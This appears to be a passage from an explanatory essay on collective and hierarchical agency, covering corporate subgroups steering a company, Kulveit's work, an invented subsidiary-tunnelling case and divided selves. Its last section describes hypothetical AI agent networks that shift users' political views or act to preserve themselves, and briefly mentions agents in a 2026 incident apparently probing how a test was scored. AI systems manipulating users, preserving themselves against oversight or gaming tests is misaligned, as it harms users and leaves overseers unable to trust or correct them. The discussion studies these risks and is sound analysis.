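The evidence in a case can help predict what a company will do even if the verdict doesn't. The facts of *Meridian* suggest that such purchases would have stopped once Koo and Ng left. In the Australian case, replacing the college's chief executive might have changed little if the college had kept paying recruiters the same way and had not restored its safeguards.

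An acquittal should be interpreted with the same care. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and under the directing-mind rule they also have to show that someone senior enough had the guilty mind. A company may therefore be acquitted even when years of its conduct make sense only as the pursuit of an unlawful goal.

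## Applying the tests to groups within groups and to single persons

A company that a court treats as one defendant may contain departments and teams and may itself belong to a corporate group. Several of these can be agents with their own goals, and one purchase order may serve some of those goals and harm others. An investigator therefore has to decide which group she is examining before she asks whether anyone steered it.

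### The same act at different levels

Suppose a company's mandated goal is profit, and it tells its sales department to win as many orders as possible. The department reports doubtful orders to the board as firm ones, because high forecasts bring it more sales staff. The board then builds a factory that stands half empty. Nobody steered the department, because everyone in it followed its mandate. But the department steered the company, of which it is a subgroup, because it hid facts the board had a right to know and so made the company act for the department's goal.

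A person can also steer a department away from its mandate for her own benefit and leave the company better off. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on the company's profit might secretly leave doubtful orders out of her reports.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a similar point about control, which they define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so losing it at a lower level needn't mean losing it at a higher one. They distinguish vertical alignment, between the goals of a part and those of the whole, from horizontal alignment between parts. The sales department's goal conflicts vertically with the company's. If the department also promised quick deliveries while the factory made goods in large batches to save money, that conflict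 would be horizontal, and neither department would be steering anyone.

### The case for a theory of hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in his 2024 post *Hierarchical Agency* that mathematics lacks a good way to describe agents made of other agents. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance and is interested in systems where it helps to treat at least two layers as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes some collections of agents a larger agent.

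Game theory describes relations between agents at the same level, such as two firms or two countries. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit co-founded, wants a "vertical game theory" for the relations between an agent and its parts. In its example, a team is in conflict with its company, and both compete for the loyalty of the same employees.

Kulveit's main requirement is that agents at every level be the same kind of formal object. If a theory represents an employee as an agent with beliefs and goals, it should represent the employer the same way and allow the employer to be part of a larger agent. It should not treat the agents at any one level as the only real ones. It should also allow agents at different levels to have different beliefs and to have goals about one another. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal.

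Existing theories meet only some of these requirements. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit tells his interviewer, Filan, that social choice theory combines the preferences of individual agents, but the result is typically something other than an agent, such as a contract. Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, can split agents into parts, but the objects have no goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make some of those predictions come true. It treats goals and beliefs as roughly the same kind of thing at every level, though he considers its mathematics unfinished.

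Kulveit thinks the gap matters, and he gives cults as an example. A cult's members approve of what they are doing and share the cult's goals, so comparing goals would reveal nothing wrong, but he thinks they have lost some of their agency to the group. A well-functioning family, by contrast, makes its members more able to pursue their own goals. An investigator who looks only for members steering a group could miss that the group has changed what its members want. To detect this, she would need evidence of what they wanted before they joined, much as she needs a captured agency's early records.

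Commenters on the post raised several objections, including that the same rules may not hold at different scales. In physics, symmetries that hold at a small scale can break at a larger one, and the behaviour of some simple computer models is hard to predict from that of their cells. Similarly, a theory that fits three people round a table may not fit three ministries. This is a reason not to assume that every level works in the same way, but using one definition of an agent at every level doesn't require that assumption.

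Another commenter suggested that agency comes in degrees, and that people have more of it than mobs, corporations or countries. This fits the pollution simulation, where a one-agent model predicted the same five countries much better under some voting rules than others. The commenter also noted that game theory usually assumes a fixed set of players, whereas companies and committees constantly form, merge and dissolve.

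A third objection was to the word "hierarchical", because a theory could be hierarchical without describing its layers in the same terms. It could, for example, give each of three layers a different job. This commenter preferred "coalitional", because coalitions divide into smaller coalitions. The dispute is partly about wording, but it is useful to an investigator because the subgroups that matter may not appear on the organisation chart.

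One commenter offered a small model that Kulveit's main requirement would allow. In it, a decision counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice, and the same test applies to one agent or to any set of agents. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Each could have a good reason to toss if it expects the other to anticipate and exploit any fixed choice. But the two together have no opponent, so tossing both coins gives them a random mixture of results, which can't be better than the best of those results. Each agent can therefore have an intention although the pair has none. If both make fixed choices, the pair can have an intention as well.

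### How far causal abstraction meets the requirement

The causal-abstraction test, which checks whether a one-agent model predicts the same results as a model of the members, satisfies the main requirement. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* defines an agent as anything, whether a citizen or a country, whose policy responds rationally to some utility. The larger agent's model is also the same kind as its members' model, so a researcher can simplify it again. For example, she can translate employees' acts into teams' acts, then translate teams' acts into the company's. The company's model still makes the right predictions if each step does and the second translation covers every change the first produces. In practice, each step is only approximately right, and the errors can build up.

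The framework handles beliefs less well. An agent that plays a best response maximises its expected utility in the model as it really is, so the framework cannot describe a company that believes something its staff know to be false. Only the first-mover version gives an agent its own beliefs, and these are about who else is an agent and what those other agents want.

Goals about other levels, such as a company's goal of having loyal employees, are also difficult to express. Utilities in this framework depend on events, such as sales or pollution, not directly on another agent's policy or preferences. A researcher could add an event that reflects loyalty, such as whether an employee turns down a rival's offer. But simplifying the model may merge the employees into the company and remove that event, so the company's utility could no longer depend on it.

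The translations also can't assign one member's decision to two separate agents in the same larger model, which is a problem when a director's single decision binds two companies or an engineer answers to both a department and a project. The framework therefore gives a common definition of agency and a way to connect neighbouring levels, but it isn't yet the vertical game theory that Kulveit wants.

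### A procedure for several levels

An investigator can still use the tests at several levels:

1. List the groups that contain the people who made the decision, from the smallest to the largest, and write down each group's mandated goal. If nobody has drawn an organisation chart, repeated cuts with the spectral method can suggest groups within groups.
2. Test whether treating each group as one agent predicts its decisions, including its reactions to change.
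3. For each group that passes, infer its goal from decisions on which neighbouring levels would want different things.
4. Compare that goal with the group's mandate and with the goals of the levels above and below.
5. Add levels one at a time, and stop when another level no longer improves predictions of decisions that weren't used to build the model.

If a group fails the second step, the investigator can still examine the groups inside it and the larger group it belongs to. For example, a company's "European division" may be only a heading in the accounts, while its national offices and the company as a whole both behave as agents. The investigator can then skip the division and compare the offices with the company.

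The fourth step has to include groups that follow their mandates. The sales department would pass a check against its own instructions, and only a comparison with the company's goal would reveal the problem.

### A subsidiary that overpays

In an invented case, a parent company owns 60 per cent of a food producer, and outside investors own the rest. The producer buys ten million cartons a year from one supplier at $1.20 each, although the market price is $1.00, so it overpays by $2 million a year. The outside investors don't know that the parent also owns all of the supplier through another company.

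There are three rival explanations. The producer's purchasing manager may be taking bribes from the supplier's sales staff. The producer itself may be paying for reliability, because the parent judges it by whether it delivers on time and this supplier has never been late. Or the parent may be tunnelling profits from the producer into the supplier.

Ignoring tax, the parent's gain from overpayment is

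gain = overpayment × (parent's share of supplier − parent's share of producer)

which is $2 million × (1.0 − 0.6), or $0.8 million a year. The outside investors lose the same amount. If the parent owned only half of the supplier, it would lose $0.2 million and have no such motive. A motive doesn't prove that the parent ordered the purchases, however, and both the manager and the producer also have reasons to overpay.

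Three changes would help to separate the explanations:

| Change | If the manager is responsible | If the producer is responsible | If the parent is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest new manager takes over | Overpayment ends | Continues | Continues |
| An equally reliable rival offers cartons at $1.00 | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| The parent sells the supplier | Continues | Continues | Ends |

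To decide whether a goal is the manager's or the producer's, the investigator can look at what happens after the manager leaves. The rival's offer distinguishes the producer's goal from the parent's, and the sale of the supplier distinguishes the manager's goal from the parent's.

Suppose the record covers 60 monthly orders. A new manager took over after the first 20, and the parent sold the supplier after the first 40. No equally reliable rival appeared.

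| Orders | Manager | Supplier's owner | Overpriced orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | First | Parent | 18 |
| 21 to 40 | Second | Parent | 17 |
| 41 to 60 | Second | Outside buyer | 2 |

The rule "overpay while the first manager is in charge" correctly predicts 39 orders (18 + 3 + 18), "overpay for reliability" 37, and "overpay while the parent owns the supplier" 53. With an error rate of 20 per cent, the 14 extra correct predictions make the record 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, times as probable under the parent's rule as under the manager's.

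Adding the manager to the parent's rule would hardly improve its predictions, because the two managers overpaid almost equally often while the parent owned the supplier. If one family controlled the parent throughout, a rule about the family would make the same 60 predictions as the parent's rule. An investigator who only wants to predict orders can therefore stop at the parent, but investors trying to recover their money would still want to know whether the family gave the instructions.

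The ratio is too large if long contracts fixed the prices, since the 60 orders might then reflect only three decisions. The supplier's new owner might also have cut prices to keep customers, which would have ended the overpayment no matter who had caused it. The investigator could check this by comparing what the supplier charged other customers before and after the sale.

If the parent is responsible, it steered the producer, as in other cases of covert tunnelling, but nobody steered the parent, because the purchases served its mandate. If the producer was buying reliability, it was following its assigned target, and it steered the parent only if it hid the cost. A bribed manager would have steered the producer and thereby also reduced the parent's profits. Whether the parent also counts as a shadow director is a separate legal question.

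### A person as a group

The procedure can also apply to parts of a person's mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child plays with blocks, one agent works to build a tower and another to knock it down. If they conflict for too long, the larger agent that controls playing weakens, and hunger or sleepiness can take over.

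The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided a person by time instead, into interests that compete because they favour rewards arriving at different moments. He argued that the value people put on a reward rises very steeply as it gets close. A simple version of his formula is

V = A/(1 + *k*D)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 and the delay is in days. Staying up late is worth 40 on the night itself, and being rested is worth 60 one day later.

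| When she compares them | Staying up late | Being rested | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before | 13.3 | 15.0 | Being rested |
| One day before | 20.0 | 20.0 | Neither |
| On the night | 40.0 | 30.0 | Staying up late |

She sincerely plans to go to bed early and then doesn't, although nothing about the rewards has changed. If each day of waiting halved a reward's value, she would prefer to stay up no matter how far ahead she decided. Ainslie thought that people can resist such reversals with personal rules, which make one choice stand for a whole series. If she decides that night for eight nights at once, being rested is worth 109.7 in total and staying up 108.7, so she narrowly prefers the early bedtimes.

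A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that treating a single human mind as several agents predicts it very poorly, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The bedtime example partly supports the objection. A single formula for one person accounts for the reversal, so calling it a struggle between two interests doesn't improve the prediction. The division is more useful if she pays for a device that locks away her phone at eleven, because she is then treating her later self like another player whose choice she expects and wants to prevent.

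Some of the tests for groups also work for single persons. An investigator can score candidate goals on a record of someone's choices if she notes how far ahead the person made each one. She can't send a substitute for the person's interest in staying up, as she could for a group member, but she can vary when the person decides. On randomly chosen days, the person could fix their bedtime two days in advance, and on other days they could choose it that night. The difference between the two sets of bedtimes would show how much the timing of the decision matters, much as drawing lots for the three regular members' seats would show how much their presence matters.

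Other tests fail for a single person. Nobody can question the person's parts separately, because they share one voice, and the answer may depend on when the person is asked. There are also no minutes or emails between the parts. Brain recordings can show activity, but not which interest it belongs to.

The definition of steering also loses its baseline when applied to a person, because she has no charter that sets her mandated goal. Her New Year's resolution is a doubtful substitute, since it may be a product of the interest that favours long-term rewards, much as a committee's rules may be the work of a coalition that rewrote them in its own favour. Secrecy is just as hard to define. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group offers a toy model in which a person consists of parts with different wants, a shared model of the world and a rule for combining the wants, such as voting. In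 this model no part could steer covertly, because parts that share all their information can't deceive one another. It is safer to say that a person's interests conflict than that one of them is steering her.

Kulveit describes some people as living under an "internal dictatorship", in which they suppress many of their own desires. He would like a theory that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. His group applies the same idea to AI systems that are supposed to do what a person wants. If her wants conflict, serving her can mean several incompatible things. A system that was good at serving her might try to make her more consistent, which the group thinks could be dangerous. An assistant that locked her phone every night would serve the wish she had two days earlier against the one she has now.

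### Goals that no AI agent in a network has

A network of AI agents could pose the opposite problem by having a goal that none of its agents has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the hypothetical example of moderation programs on a large social network. Each program tries only to keep users engaged or to remove content they dislike, but together the programs gradually and systematically shift users' political views. More advanced agents might also come to depend on one another so heavily that the network acts to preserve itself, even if no single agent does. AI agents can copy themselves, share information and change their behaviour more easily than people can, which might make it easier for them to form a larger agent.

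The report calls this discussion speculative. When it appeared in February 2025, its contributors knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Simple robots had built large structures without central coordination, but they posed no obvious risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 isn't a clear example of such agency, because many of the individual agents seem to have shared the attack's apparent goal of understanding how the test was scored.

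Looking for a steering subgroup wouldn't help with the moderation programs, since none of them has the political result as a goal and none is hiding anything. Replacing them one at a time might make little difference. A better test would be to change the network so that shifting users' views no longer increased engagement. If the shift stopped, it would have been a side effect of pursuing engagement. If the programs found new ways to produce it, the network would be behaving as though it had a political goal, and the investigator would have to examine how the programs interact to find what was sustaining that goal.
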